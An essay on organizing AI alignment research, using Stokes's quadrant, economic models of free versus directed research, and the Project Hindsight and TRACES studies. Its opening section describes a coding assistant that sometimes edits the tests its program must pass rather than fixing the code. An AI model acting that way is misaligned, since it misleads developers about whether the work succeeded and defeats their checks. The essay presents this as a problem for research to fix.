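# How to organize AI alignment research: separate basic and applied institutions, or mission-driven hybrids

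## Basic, applied and use-inspired research, and where alignment work falls

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when people cannot easily check the result. It ranges from mathematics, such as theories of what a goal-directed agent is, to engineering training methods for models that millions of people use. People who organize the field have to decide whether to put theory and engineering in separate institutions or in organizations that pursue understanding and practical use together.

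A foundation faces this decision when it chooses between endowing an institute of mathematicians and paying for a team that works beside the engineers of an AI company (a firm that trains frontier models, the most capable models of their time). A research director faces it when deciding who picks the problems. A young researcher with offers from both kinds of group has to weigh, among other things, more freedom against more access to the systems they would study.

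One problem from the mathematical end of alignment research is how an agent can work out what would happen if it took each available action. Suppose a program can read its own code and must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If it can prove from its code that it will take the five, then the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true, because in ordinary logic any "if" statement with a false first half is true. The program may then take the five because of that statement. No product has this fault, but the puzzle matters because a standard account of rational choice breaks down when the agent is part of the world it reasons about.

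An applied problem, by contrast, is how to change a coding assistant's training when it sometimes edits the tests its program has to pass instead of fixing the program. The developer wants to stop this without making the assistant worse at coding. A solution works if it reduces the tampering. A theory of why the assistant did it would be welcome but isn't necessary.

Success in alignment research is awkward to measure because the field's mission is preventive, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). It aims to ensure that certain harms never occur, whereas most AI research aims to improve performance on tasks. The usual rewards for novelty and quick publication therefore undervalue work on rare, extreme risks. If those rewards are a poor guide to what deserves work, the institutions that hire researchers and set their tasks have more responsibility for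 deciding.

### Bush's case for protected basic research

The classic argument for separating basic and applied research dates from the end of the Second World War. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had directed American wartime research, wrote *Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), a plan for peacetime science, at President Roosevelt's request. He described basic research as work "performed without thought of practical ends". In his account, basic research produces general knowledge that helps with many practical problems but may not completely solve any of them, and applied research provides the complete answers.

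Bush argues that new products depend on new principles, so basic research sets the pace of technology. Nobody can predict which project will succeed, although some fraction surely will, and medical advances often come from remote subjects. He concludes that researchers should follow their own curiosity. Universities and endowed institutes can give them that freedom, while industry works under fixed goals and constant commercial pressure. And since basic research is "essentially noncommercial", industry will not pay for enough of it. By his figures, yearly research spending by industry and government, almost all of it applied, rose from $140 million in 1930 to $309 million in 1940. Spending by colleges and universities rose from $20 million to $31 million, while spending by the endowed institutes fell. He asked for about $10 million a year in federal support at first, rising to perhaps $50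 million.

Later writers condensed this into the "linear model", in which innovation starts with basic research and passes through applied research and development to production. Many of them credit Bush with the model, but Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, found that nobody had documented where it came from. Parts of Bush's report fit the model poorly. He wrote that much government science lay between basic and applied research, with practical objectives that required long fundamental investigation. He also wrote that penicillin reached the troops quickly because a government program coordinated research and development.

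In *Completing the Bush Model*, the political scientist Donald Stokes identified two claims in Bush's report. The first is that basic research proceeds without thought of use, and that applied work drives it out when the two mix. The second is that basic research, left alone, will end up driving technology. Stokes also explained why these claims caught on. Scientists wanted federal money to continue after the war with far less federal control. Bush proposed one broad agency to give them that, but Washington spread the work among the Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health. The National Science Foundation, created in 1950, was left with the narrower job of supporting mostly pure research at universities, which suited Bush's doctrine. The separation of basic from applied science was thus partly a result of how Washington happened to divide research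 among agencies. Stokes thought a single agency would have put the first claim under intolerable pressure, because it would have had to plan research for every need of the government.

### Stokes's two questions

Louis Pasteur's work does not fit on a single line from basic to applied research. He wanted to understand disease and fermentation at the most fundamental level, and he wanted to use that understanding to protect silkworms from disease, sheep from anthrax and people from rabies, and to keep wine from spoiling. Placing him in the middle of the line would suggest that he cared moderately about each aim, when he cared strongly about both. Stokes therefore classified research on two dimensions, by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it.

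| | Use is not an aim | Use is an aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Understanding is an aim** | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Understanding is not an aim** | Stokes left this cell unnamed | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Niels Bohr sought a model of the atom with no immediate use in mind. Thomas Edison gave his staff no time to consider the deeper meaning of what they found while developing electric lighting. When he heated a filament in a vacuum and saw what is now called the Edison effect, he recorded it and moved on. The historian Nathan Rosenberg suggested to Stokes that Edison might have shared the Nobel Prize for the discovery of the electron if he had pursued it. Stokes noted only that the table's unnamed cell is not empty. He took this as a sign that the two dimensions are real and that the table does more than redraw the old spectrum from basic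 to applied research.

In alignment, basic research (also called "foundational") is done to gain understanding, and applied research is done to solve a specified practical problem. In use-inspired basic research, researchers seek fundamental understanding but choose the work because of a practical need.

The central point of Stokes's *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) has since become official doctrine in the United States. In *Science: A New Golden Age*, Michael Kratsios (2026), the director of the White House science office, wrote that the linear model no longer holds, because engineering keeps raising scientific questions and basic results keep making new engineering possible. He added that American companies spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than triple what government and higher education spend together, and that their basic research now rivals that of the universities.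 This is hard to reconcile with Bush's belief that industry would leave basic research alone. *Science: A Long Wave*, a reply from the science policy center CSPO, welcomed the conclusion but considered it late, because American institutions had been adapting since the 1970s, for example through the law that encouraged universities to patent discoveries and through SEMATECH, a consortium of chip makers.

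The failure of the linear model does not settle whether basic and applied research should share institutions. Kratsios himself recommends both time-limited teams to work on particular bottlenecks and curiosity-driven institutes with stable, long-term support. According to *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes never argued that Pasteur's cell was better than Bohr's or Edison's, or that governments should favor it. This may be slightly too strong, since in his essay Stokes wanted science policy to emphasize use-inspired work. But his cells classify pieces of research rather than institutions, so a university can do work in Pasteur's cell and a company can do work in Bohr's.

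### Where alignment work falls

Some alignment work is easy to place. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then train the first to produce outputs that the second scores highly. The aim is a better-behaved product, which puts RLHF in Edison's cell. Most model evaluations belong there too. A developer who tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack wants to know, usually soon, whether to release it.

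Singular learning theory can fall in two cells, depending on why researchers study it. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed this branch of statistics for models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same behavior. The theory assigns each region of parameter settings a score of roughly *nL* + λ log *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average error in that region and λ is a measure of its complexity. Bayesian learning favors the region with the lowest score. With little data, it can therefore favor a simple solution that makes more errors over a complex one that makes fewer, and this preference can reverse as the data grow. Research on the theory as pure statistics belongs in Bohr's cell. Alignment researchers study it to find out when a model will learn the rule its developers meant and when it will learn a different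 rule that only matches it on the training examples, which puts their work in Pasteur's cell.

Interpretability, the study of what a trained model's internal computations represent and do, is split over this issue. *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety* describes one camp that applies simple techniques to safety problems in small steps, and another that takes bigger risks to develop new tools and theory for explaining neural networks. The paper compares this split to the one between basic and applied science, and proposes Stokes's use-inspired basic research, which starts from practical problems and aims for deep understanding.

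Agent foundations, the source of the puzzle of the two bills, is the mathematical and conceptual study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. Its subject makes it look like Bohr's physics, and people often choose its problems as a mathematician would. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, advises readers to choose an open problem from a branch of mathematics they already know well and to begin with proofs about a very simple version of it. It also asks whether mathematics can help to design AI that is more legible and steerable. The research is therefore meant to be useful, but researchers choose problems by personal taste. Stokes's table has no box for that combination, though it matters to anyone deciding how much freedom to give researchers.

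### Work that resists placing

In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, Adam Shimi (2021) divided the field into two kinds of work. Conceptual work clarifies confused ideas, such as deception or power-seeking in AI systems, and looks for solutions to the problems this reveals. Applied work tests those ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields, such as deep learning, to alignment questions. Shimi thought neither was useful without the other, because people doing only conceptual work would know what to do but have no means of doing it in time, while people doing only applied work would build well without knowing what to be careful of. He also wrote that applied work fitted machine learning conferences, used skills that universities teach, and had "completely dwarfed" conceptual work in researchers, publications and prestige.

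Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for agent foundations, objected in the comments that some of his colleagues' work fit neither half of Shimi's division. They were running software experiments on new foundations for optimization, far outside current machine learning. Shimi answered that he was classifying research, not researchers, so the experiments were applied and the rest of the work was conceptual. He conceded that these experiments lacked the usual advantages of applied work, such as a place at the big conferences. Bensinger suggested instead classifying work by whether it concerns today's kind of AI or a new kind, and separately by whether it happens at a whiteboard or in code. His objection matters for designing institutions because code written for an AI that does not exist yet can be as far from deployment as a theorem is.

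Bensinger also said that agent foundations began when MIRI tried to sketch how to align an advanced AI and ran into problems with self-reference and counterfactuals. He said MIRI tried to solve them quickly so that it could return to the sketch. On that account, the most abstract work in alignment began in Pasteur's cell. Outsiders place it in Bohr's cell because its use is so distant.

In 2024 Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed defining alignment research by properties of the research itself rather than by its effects. He argued that effects are too hard to foresee. RLHF makes a language model both more obedient and more capable, and researchers disagree about which effects are good because they disagree about which dangers are likely. He defined alignment research as work that is strong on two properties. The first is attention to the worst thing a model might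 do, whereas most machine learning research improves average performance. The second is a scientific approach, especially one that studies a model's internal cognition as well as its behavior. This definition would leave out much of the applied work that AI companies call alignment, so estimates of the field's size depend heavily on the definition used.

One critic preferred to define alignment research more simply, as research whose main goal is to make AI systems aligned. Ngo replied that many interpretability researchers just want to know how neural networks work, that readers cannot tell researchers' motives from a paper, and that funders who used this definition would reward people for professing the right beliefs. He would rather give an interpretability job to someone fascinated by networks, while another commenter preferred someone who cares how AI turns out. Ngo's objection also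 applies to Stokes's questions, which concern what inspires the researcher. Institutions are a little easier to classify because they usually publish their mandates, even if their staff privately have other motives.

### The split arrangement and the hybrid

A split arrangement places basic and applied research in different institutions with different mandates. A university institute might study agents and learning while an AI company develops training methods. A hybrid is one organization that does both under one mission.

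The best short argument for separate institutions is Bush's worry about mixing basic and applied research. Urgent work tends to displace slow work when both need the same people, and an AI company always has some defect in its current model that a good theorist could help fix. Theory may matter most for future systems whose work people cannot check, and there is no customer pressure yet to solve the problems of those systems. An institute with its own money can work on such a problem for ten years. But researchers who are separated from commerce are still subject to fashion. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* criticizes rewards for novelty and fast publication, which are largely academic, and Shimi's conceptual researchers had trouble with conferences rather than with commercial pressure.

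The best argument for a hybrid is that it places researchers where new phenomena appear. Stokes describes how Irving Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric was making. No scientist had seen such surfaces before the factories produced them. Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics, and the same research laid the basis for patents that secured the company's market. Frontier models are also manufactured objects with behavior that nobody had seen before, and the people who train them see it first. A hybrid can let theorists study that behavior alongside engineers who could use the results. It needs a practical target that both groups accept, and some researchers propose the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use.

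Stokes, however, chose Langmuir and Pasteur after they had succeeded, so their cases cannot show how often companies stifled such work. In its reply to Kratsios, CSPO raises another difficulty by asking "Use for whom?" A hybrid's mission determines whose use counts, and in a company the customers' or shareholders' use may come before the public's.

Three outcomes matter in choosing between the arrangements. Research productivity is how much sound and useful knowledge a given amount of money and talent produces. Problem selection is how researchers or their managers decide what to work on, and an arrangement does well here if important problems get attention even when they bring no early reward. Technology transfer is getting research results into systems that people use. An arrangement can do well on one outcome and badly on another. For example, an institute may prove excellent theorems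 that no developer reads.

The general evidence on organizing research consists of economic models of who should choose the problem, studies that trace technologies back to their sources, comparisons of funding rules, and histories of particular laboratories. The evidence on alignment consists of counts of who works on what, accounts of how methods came to be used in deployed systems, and the records of organizations that have tried each arrangement.

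## Economic models of who should choose the research problem

Bush expected industry to underfund basic research, and economists later explained why. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, and then he no longer needs to pay. Patents solve only part of the problem. A firm that discovers that a metal resists heat may be able to charge people who use the metal for that purpose, but it has little hope of charging an inventor who hears of the discovery and tests related metals. Basic research mostly helps other researchers in this way, so Arrow expected firms to neglect it more than other research. He wanted government or other nonprofit bodies to pay for it.

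Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, recalled that his 1959 paper had taken much the same view. It had also favored universities and public laboratories over business laboratories because they were more willing to publish. By 2006 he thought it too simple to explain universities as a remedy for market failure, because this does not show why universities do well what firms do badly.

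Market failure is a reason to subsidize basic research, but it doesn't explain why the subsidized researchers should work in a different kind of organization, since a government could pay a company to do the research and require it to publish. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) raised this objection and proposed an answer based on creative control, the researcher's right to choose the problem and the method.

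### Free and directed research

In their model, an idea must pass through *k* stages to become a product worth *V*. If any stage fails, the line of research is worth nothing. At each stage a researcher can work on a useful project, which carries the idea forward with probability *p*, or on some other project, which does not. Researchers find out which project they prefer only after studying the idea. With probability α they prefer the useful one. If they have to work on the project they like less, they lose satisfaction worth *z*.

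Universities let researchers choose their projects, so academic researchers accept a wage *w*ₐ = *R*, the amount they could earn in another profession. In a firm, the owner chooses, and she always chooses the useful project. Researchers know they will dislike it with probability 1 − α, so they ask for *w*ₚ = *R* + (1 − α)*z*. The owner might like to pay less by promising them freedom, but nobody would believe her, because once they have joined she can buy laboratory equipment that suits only the useful project.

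Let Π be the value of reaching the next stage, or *V* at the last stage. One researcher working at the current stage then produces an expected value of:

- *p*Π − *R* − (1 − α)*z* under direction
- α*p*Π − *R* when free

The difference is (1 − α)(*p*Π − *z*), so direction is better when *p*Π > *z*. Direction changes what a researcher does only when he would have preferred the other project. In that case, it adds a chance *p* of reaching something worth Π, at a cost of *z*.

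The value Π rises as a line of research gets closer to a product, because fewer things can still go wrong. So if directing research is worthwhile at one stage, it is worthwhile at every later stage, and free research should come before directed research. Aghion and colleagues proved that this order holds even when some stages are much harder than others. A very hard stage weakens the case for direction at that stage, but it also lowers the value of reaching it, which weakens the case for direction at the stages before it.

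### A worked example

Suppose a line of research has six stages and a payoff of 20. Each stage succeeds half the time when researchers work on the useful project, and they prefer that project half the time. Let *z* be 1 and *R* be 0, so that researchers who choose their own projects cost nothing and directed ones cost 0.5. The calculation works backwards from the last stage, using the value of the better choice at each stage to value the stage before it.

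| Stage | Value of success (Π) | *p*Π | Value if directed | Value if free | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 9.5 | 5 | Directed |
| 5 | 9.5 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 2.38 | Directed |
| 4 | 4.25 | 2.13 | 1.63 | 1.06 | Directed |
| 3 | 1.63 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.41 | Free |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.10 | Free |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.45 | 0.025 | Free |

The best plan leaves the first three stages free and directs the last three, which makes the research line worth 0.025 at the start. With all six stages free, the line would be worth about 0.005. No firm would begin the line if it had to direct all six stages, because the line would then be worth −0.67. If the payoff doubles to 40, the best plan switches to directed work at the third stage instead of the fourth.

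A firm may also take over too soon. In the example, it could make a profit from the third stage onwards, but taking over at that stage is worth 0.31, while free research is worth 0.41. With one researcher per stage, the early takeover doubles the chance that the line succeeds, but it costs more in extra wages than the extra chance is worth.

That changes when the size of the team can vary. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, eight stages lead to a payoff of 100, and each researcher on the useful project has an independent 10 percent chance of success. The best plan leaves researchers free for three stages and directs them for five, which gives a success probability of 0.078 and an expected value of 2.08. If a firm takes over as soon as it can make any profit, at the second stage, the probability falls to 0.044 and the value to 0.06. Because the payoff is remote and wages are high, the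 firm hires only about two researchers for that stage, and they succeed 20 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent at a university. This comparison favors the university, which can hire without limit because its researchers cost nothing. If it had to pay wages, its best team could be larger or smaller than the firm's.

### Detours and mixed forms of control

Aghion and colleagues first treated the other project as a waste of time, then supposed that it sometimes produces a revolutionary idea that starts new lines of research, each too long for a firm to pursue. Directing research then also means giving up these new lines, so the condition for direction becomes *p*Π > *z* + *D*, where *D* is their expected value. Research should therefore stay free for longer. As suggestive evidence that firms develop ideas narrowly, they cited a study of 49 companies backed by venture capital, only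 one of which changed its main line of business. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues later applied the model to mouse genetics in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, where they expected private researchers to concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents.

In the six-stage example, *D* would have to exceed 1.125 before the fourth stage should be free. A new line identical to the original would be worth only 0.025 at its start, so a detour would have to yield more than 44 such lines on average. The argument from happy accidents therefore works only if they lead to much larger prizes than the original research.

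Aghion and colleagues also relaxed the sharp contrast between universities and firms, since companies such as 3M and Google have let some employees spend a day a week on their own research. In the extended model, an owner can direct researchers only if she first makes the effort to understand the project. Early on the payoff is remote, so she makes little effort and leaves them largely alone. As the product gets closer, she learns more and interferes more, and their wages rise to compensate. But she agrees the wage before she chooses her effort, so she still cannot commit to leaving them alone, and she may interfere more than is efficient in the early stages.

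A university can also use pay to get useful work done, as a firm does. If some researchers only mildly dislike the useful project, a small bonus or prize will persuade them to do it, while the others carry on as before. A bonus large enough to persuade everyone would cost at least as much as paying them to work under direction. In this model, an institute with a mission can reasonably offer modest rewards for useful work, but it should let researchers with strong preferences choose their own projects.

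These extensions allow a hybrid organization to give researchers freedom in early stages and direct their work in later ones. The difficulty is getting researchers to believe the promise of freedom. Aghion and colleagues suggest that nonprofit status helps, because a university president whose pay does not depend on profit has little reason to learn enough about the research to interfere. An AI company would need some other safeguard, and alignment researchers at such companies have at times lost freedom they once had.

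### How much researchers pay for freedom

The model depends on researchers accepting lower pay in return for freedom. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tested this on biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had several job offers. He compared the offers each person received, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which hides any trade-off between the two. Across 123 offers, jobs that allowed scientists to publish paid about 25 percent less. The difference disappeared when he did not compare offers within each person.

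More than 90 percent of the offers allowed publication, so the estimate depends on the few that did not. It also measures the right to publish, while the model is about the right to choose a project. Jobs that let scientists continue their earlier research also paid less, but that result became statistically uncertain once Stern controlled for the type of employer.

If free researchers cost 25 percent less than directed ones, free research would have a smaller role than in the worked example, where free researchers cost nothing. At a stage too early for any firm, free research would be worth its cost only if α, the fraction of the time that free researchers do useful work, were above 0.75. Below that threshold, an institute of free researchers would have no role in the model. Aghion and colleagues introduced their argument with private scientists who cost $200,000 a year and academic ones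 who cost $100,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.5.

They reasonably replied that Stern's small estimate covers only people willing to consider both kinds of job, and that some scientists would not work under direction at any wage. The model also leaves out the salaries of the supervisors a firm needs. Even so, its case for free institutes holds only if researchers usually choose useful problems without direction, or would demand much higher pay to give up that choice.

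### What changes when the subject is alignment

Most of the benefit of alignment research goes to society, while a company counts only the part it can earn. Suppose that the line in the example is worth 40 to society and 10 to a company. Direction would be worth its cost to society from the third stage, but the company would not take up the work until the fourth. The company may also direct researchers towards a different project. In the economic model, the most profitable project is always the one that advances the line, but an AI company might earn more by making its current AI model more pleasant to use than by solving a problem that will arise only in later ones. Direction is then worth less to society, and the concerns of Arrow and Nelson apply again.

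A larger payoff has the opposite effect if the person in charge counts all of it. In the six-stage example, directing every stage becomes the best plan once the payoff passes 95. Someone who thinks alignment is enormously important could therefore use this model to argue for a directed nonprofit or government program. But each extra stage roughly doubles the payoff required, so the argument also depends on how far the research is from use.

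The person in charge must also know which project is useful. That is plausible for a team that wants to stop a coding assistant from tampering with tests, but much less so for the theory of agents. Arrow recommended a wide variety of studies at the start of a field, when there is little evidence for preferring one to another. Nelson went further and said that researchers often did not even imagine the path their work eventually took, let alone give it a probability. If he is right, nobody can estimate *p* or *k* for the early stages of such a field, and the calculation is only an aid to thinking.

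Some alignment research also needs computing power and access to frontier models, which AI companies control. In the model, free and directed researchers working on the useful project are equally likely to succeed. If lack of access halved the free researchers' success rate in the original example, directing research would become worthwhile from the third stage instead of the fourth. The value of the whole line would still fall by about four-fifths, because the first two stages would still be too early for a company and would be left to free researchers without access. Giving these researchers access would therefore be better than moving them into the company. Access matters far less to a mathematician proving theorems about agents.

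The gain from choosing the right arrangement at a stage is proportional to 1 − α, where α is the probability that researchers would choose the useful project anyway. If α is 0.9, putting the wrong party in charge loses a fifth as much value as it would if α were 0.5, provided the later stages are worth the same. An organization that hires people who care about its mission therefore loses less if it chooses the wrong arrangement.

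The model is weakest where research does not move in one direction, from free institutes to companies. Enforcing that sequence would have kept Langmuir away from the factory-made surfaces he explained, and it would keep alignment researchers away from the deployed models whose unexpected behavior they study.

### Adding a deadline

Alignment research may also face a deadline, since a method for safely training a dangerous kind of system is worth much less after developers have deployed that system. Aghion and colleagues did not include a deadline, but one can be added to the six-stage example to test whether urgency favors direction. Suppose that each stage has a 30 percent risk of finishing too late, whoever chooses the problem, so its expected payoff is multiplied by 0.7.

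The switch to direction then comes later, because the deadline reduces what the research can achieve while researchers still want the same extra pay for accepting direction. Direction is worthwhile only at the last two stages. At the fourth stage, free research is worth 0.31 and directed research 0.12. The value of the research line at its start falls from 0.025 to 0.0017, about fifteenfold. Multiplying by 0.7 six times accounts for a fall of about 8.5 times, and the rest comes from wages that do not shrink with the payoff.

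Even if free researchers are slower, directing the fourth stage would become the better choice only if their chance of finishing it in time were below about 27 percent, compared with 70 percent for directed researchers.

A deadline hurts long lines of research more than short ones. A three-stage line with the same payoff loses about four-fifths of its value, while the six-stage line loses more than nine-tenths. Funders in a hurry might therefore drop the long lines and fund short ones, which are mostly close enough to practical use that directing the research makes sense. The field would then contain more directed research, but only because funders had abandoned the long lines, and directing those lines would not have saved them.

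### Tolerating early failure

A researcher who is free to choose a problem may still avoid a risky one if an early failure would end his funding. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies how to pay someone to try a new method when the employer can see the results but not which method the person used. The model has two periods, each ending in success or failure.

Suppose the usual method works half the time. A new method has a 40 percent chance of being good. If it is good, it works 90 percent of the time, and if not, 10 percent. Its chance of success on the first attempt is therefore 42 percent, lower than the usual method's. But a success raises the estimated chance that it will work the next time to 79 percent, and after a failure the researcher can return to the usual method. Trying the new method first gives an average of 1.04 successes over two periods, compared with 1 from using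 the usual method twice.

A bonus for success in the first period would discourage this experiment, because the usual method is more likely to earn it. Manso's best contract for exploration gives no reward for early success alone. The employer pays for later success, even if it follows an early failure. With the numbers above, two successes in a row are the best sign that the researcher tried something new, since explorers achieve them 33 percent of the time and others 25 percent. For more radical experiments, an early failure can be the better sign, and the employer may do best to reward it.

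Encouraging exploration requires a long-term commitment. Manso showed that a series of short contracts always does this worse than one long contract, and sometimes cannot do it at all. Short contracts do just as well for routine work. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also makes the safe method more attractive. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, a laboratory experiment by Ederer and Manso, found that plans that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success led to more innovation than either fixed wages or ordinary performance pay. A comparison of biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with other leading biologists tests the same idea on working scientists.

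The result gives some support to long grants and secure jobs, but not to leaving researchers unevaluated. Fixed wages did worse in the experiment, and researchers in the model need timely feedback. Evaluation and timely feedback are both hard to provide in alignment research because it aims to prevent harms that may be years away. A funder would need an earlier sign of success, such as a theory that correctly predicts how the next generation of models will behave. A company or an institute could offer such a contract if it can keep a promise for several years.

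### Why a company needs research of its own

The main theoretical case for hybrids starts from the difficulty of using other people's research. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, which they argued depends mostly on what the firm's people already know. They cited, among other evidence, a study in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal. Reading about a field is rarely enough to gain the necessary knowledge, and much of it comes from doing research in the field.

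Arrow's account needs a correction, because the free flow of results between organizations can lead firms to do more research, even though it also lets them wait for others to do it. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, assumed that firms do research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. The more useful knowledge there is outside a firm, the more the firm gains from being able to understand it. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, add that firms may still do less research than would be best for society.

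The value of this ability is hard to measure. An earlier study found that drug companies that encouraged scientists to publish were about 40 percent more productive in research. Taking part in outside science may explain only part of this advantage because, as Stern pointed out, such companies also pay scientists less. By his rough calculation, a 20 percent saving on salaries would let a company employ nearly 15 percent more scientists, which would account for around 40 percent of the measured advantage. Some of the rest may come from attracting better scientists.

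The argument implies that an AI company cannot leave all its thinking about alignment to an outside institute. A company where nobody has worked on the theory of agents is unlikely to notice when a theorem is relevant to a training method. One well-read employee may not be enough, because colleagues need some background to use what that person tells them. Likewise, an institute's mathematicians may not know which of their assumptions real systems violate if they have never trained a model.

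This is a reason to do some basic research inside companies, though most of it could still be done elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a group can share so much specialized knowledge and language that it stops learning from outsiders. This could happen to a single large hybrid as easily as to an isolated institute. They also thought that a firm that neglects a field early may later lack the knowledge to see that the field has become important. An AI company that waits for alignment theory to prove useful before hiring anyone who understands it may therefore be unable to tell when it has become useful.

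## Tracing technologies back to the research behind them

The economic case for free research depends on how often researchers who choose their own problems produce something useful. One way to find out is to take a working technology, list the advances it depended on, identify who made each one and why, and classify the work as basic or applied. Two parts of the American government did this in the 1960s and got almost opposite results.

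### Project Hindsight

The Defense Department's *Project Hindsight* (1969) examined what the department had gained from its research spending since the Second World War. Teams of military scientists and engineers studied 20 systems, including missiles, a radar, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. In each one, they looked for knowledge that the designers of its predecessor had not used. They asked the engineers where this knowledge came from, then asked the people the engineers named, and continued until they reached whoever first had the idea. They worked backwards because researchers seldom know all the uses that others have found for their results.

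The teams recorded 710 "events", each a new idea and the first test of whether it worked. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the study, estimated that an exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many. A single event almost never accounted for much of a system's improvement. The new howitzer needed five to seven events, and the step from the Minuteman I missile to the Minuteman II needed about 50. *Project Hindsight*, a summary that Sherwin and Isenson published in 1967, reported that only 10 percent of the innovations existed when engineers designed the older systems.

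The final report classified the events by what had prompted the work:

| What prompted the work | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Undirected scientific research | 0.2% |
| Directed scientific research | 9% |
| Technology for general military use | 27% |
| Technology for a planned system | 41% |
| Technology for a system already in engineering development | 20% |
| Technology for other purposes | 3% |

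Directed research started with a stated problem and its results went back to whoever had posed it, while undirected research started with an observation and its results went to other scientists. By this count, undirected science accounted for one or two of the 710 events. Directed basic research reached weapons development about nine years after it was conceived, while some undirected research took 20 years or more.

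### Who posed the problem and who solved it

In the weapons programs, the people who chose the problem usually didn't choose the method. More than 85 percent of the technological events in Project Hindsight came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. In about 72 percent of these cases, researchers took the technical initiative, rather than the engineers who needed the answer.

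Isenson thought some programs had been especially productive because they divided control between managers and researchers. The Air Force's Navaho missile, for example, needed guidance and engines far beyond anything available. Managers set specific goals but let researchers explore several ways of reaching them, and many other weapons later used the results. A hybrid organization could do the same by choosing the problems and leaving the methods to its researchers.

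Scientists rarely gave engineers a fundamentally new way to reach a goal. The teams found only two recent cases: the thermal battery, and the transistor together with other solid-state devices. More often, scientists helped by explaining a process or phenomenon that engineers were already using, much as Langmuir explained the surfaces inside General Electric's components.

How the ideas traveled depended on the kind of work. Users learned of 53 percent of the scientific results through written reports and 45 percent through personal contact. For advances in design, personal contact accounted for 79 percent. Conferences and seminars accounted for 3 percent or less in every category, although some of the personal contacts may have begun at them. An isolated institute can therefore hope to pass on its theory through publication, but it will find it harder to take part in the later steps, where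 people learned mostly through personal contact.

Research done for other purposes was seldom used in weapons. The Defense Department directly funded 85 percent of the events, although industry and other agencies had provided roughly 40 percent of the money spent in the same fields. This may be partly because the other agencies' spending grew large only in the late 1950s, which left little time for it to produce results that weapons could use.

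The study also contains a warning against letting one authority choose the problems. Isenson looked at several important scientific contributions that came from outside a field's group of recognized experts. In each case, the researcher had disagreed with his peers about the right approach, left the group and found funding elsewhere. Isenson concluded that every field needs several independent funders. But he looked only at dissenters who turned out to be right, so these cases cannot show how much money the mistaken ones wasted.

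### The reply from the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation, which had a stake in pure research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology produced it, working closely with the foundation's staff. They traced the research behind five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping molecules in a frozen solid to study them.

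Some of their histories go back to the 1850s. The history of ferrites, ceramic magnets that early computers used for memory, begins in 1895 with research on crystal chemistry that could not have been aimed at building a computer memory. It then follows work on telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, which peaked in the 1930s, and ends in the early 1950s, when computers created a commercial use for ferrites.

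The researchers classified about 70 percent of the events as "non-mission" research, meaning a search for knowledge without special regard for its application. This work peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The remaining events were either mission-oriented research, which served a specific application, or product development.

### Why the two studies disagree

The usual explanation is that the Hindsight teams did not look back far enough. They generally stopped at 1945, though they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. If undirected research often takes more than 20 years to reach a product, a search of that length will miss much of it.

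The figures in TRACES show roughly how much Hindsight's cut-off matters. Twenty years before an innovation, 70 percent of its non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38 percent of its mission-oriented events. Removing all these early events would reduce the non-mission share from 70 percent to somewhere between 41 and 53 percent, depending on how much of the remaining work was product development. The cut-off is a serious flaw in Hindsight, but it cannot by itself explain why Hindsight's figure was only 0.2 percent.

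The definition of basic research matters more. Hindsight's teams classified all eight events they recorded in the history of the transistor as directed research, because they took place at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had practical aims. Yet Isenson himself doubted that anyone could have invented the transistor without the quantum theory of solids. Stokes would have put much of this work in Pasteur's cell. Counting all of Hindsight's scientific events as basic would raise the basic share from 0.2 percent to about 9 percent.

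The tiny figure for undirected research therefore shows that almost all the recent science weapons designers used came from organizations or programs with a practical mission, not that basic research was useless to them. This is some evidence for hybrids, although the cut-off also excluded older science from universities. TRACES may instead overstate the role of non-mission research. Each of its teams classified its own events under loose definitions and could easily count research as non-mission if it served an industry in general but no specific product.

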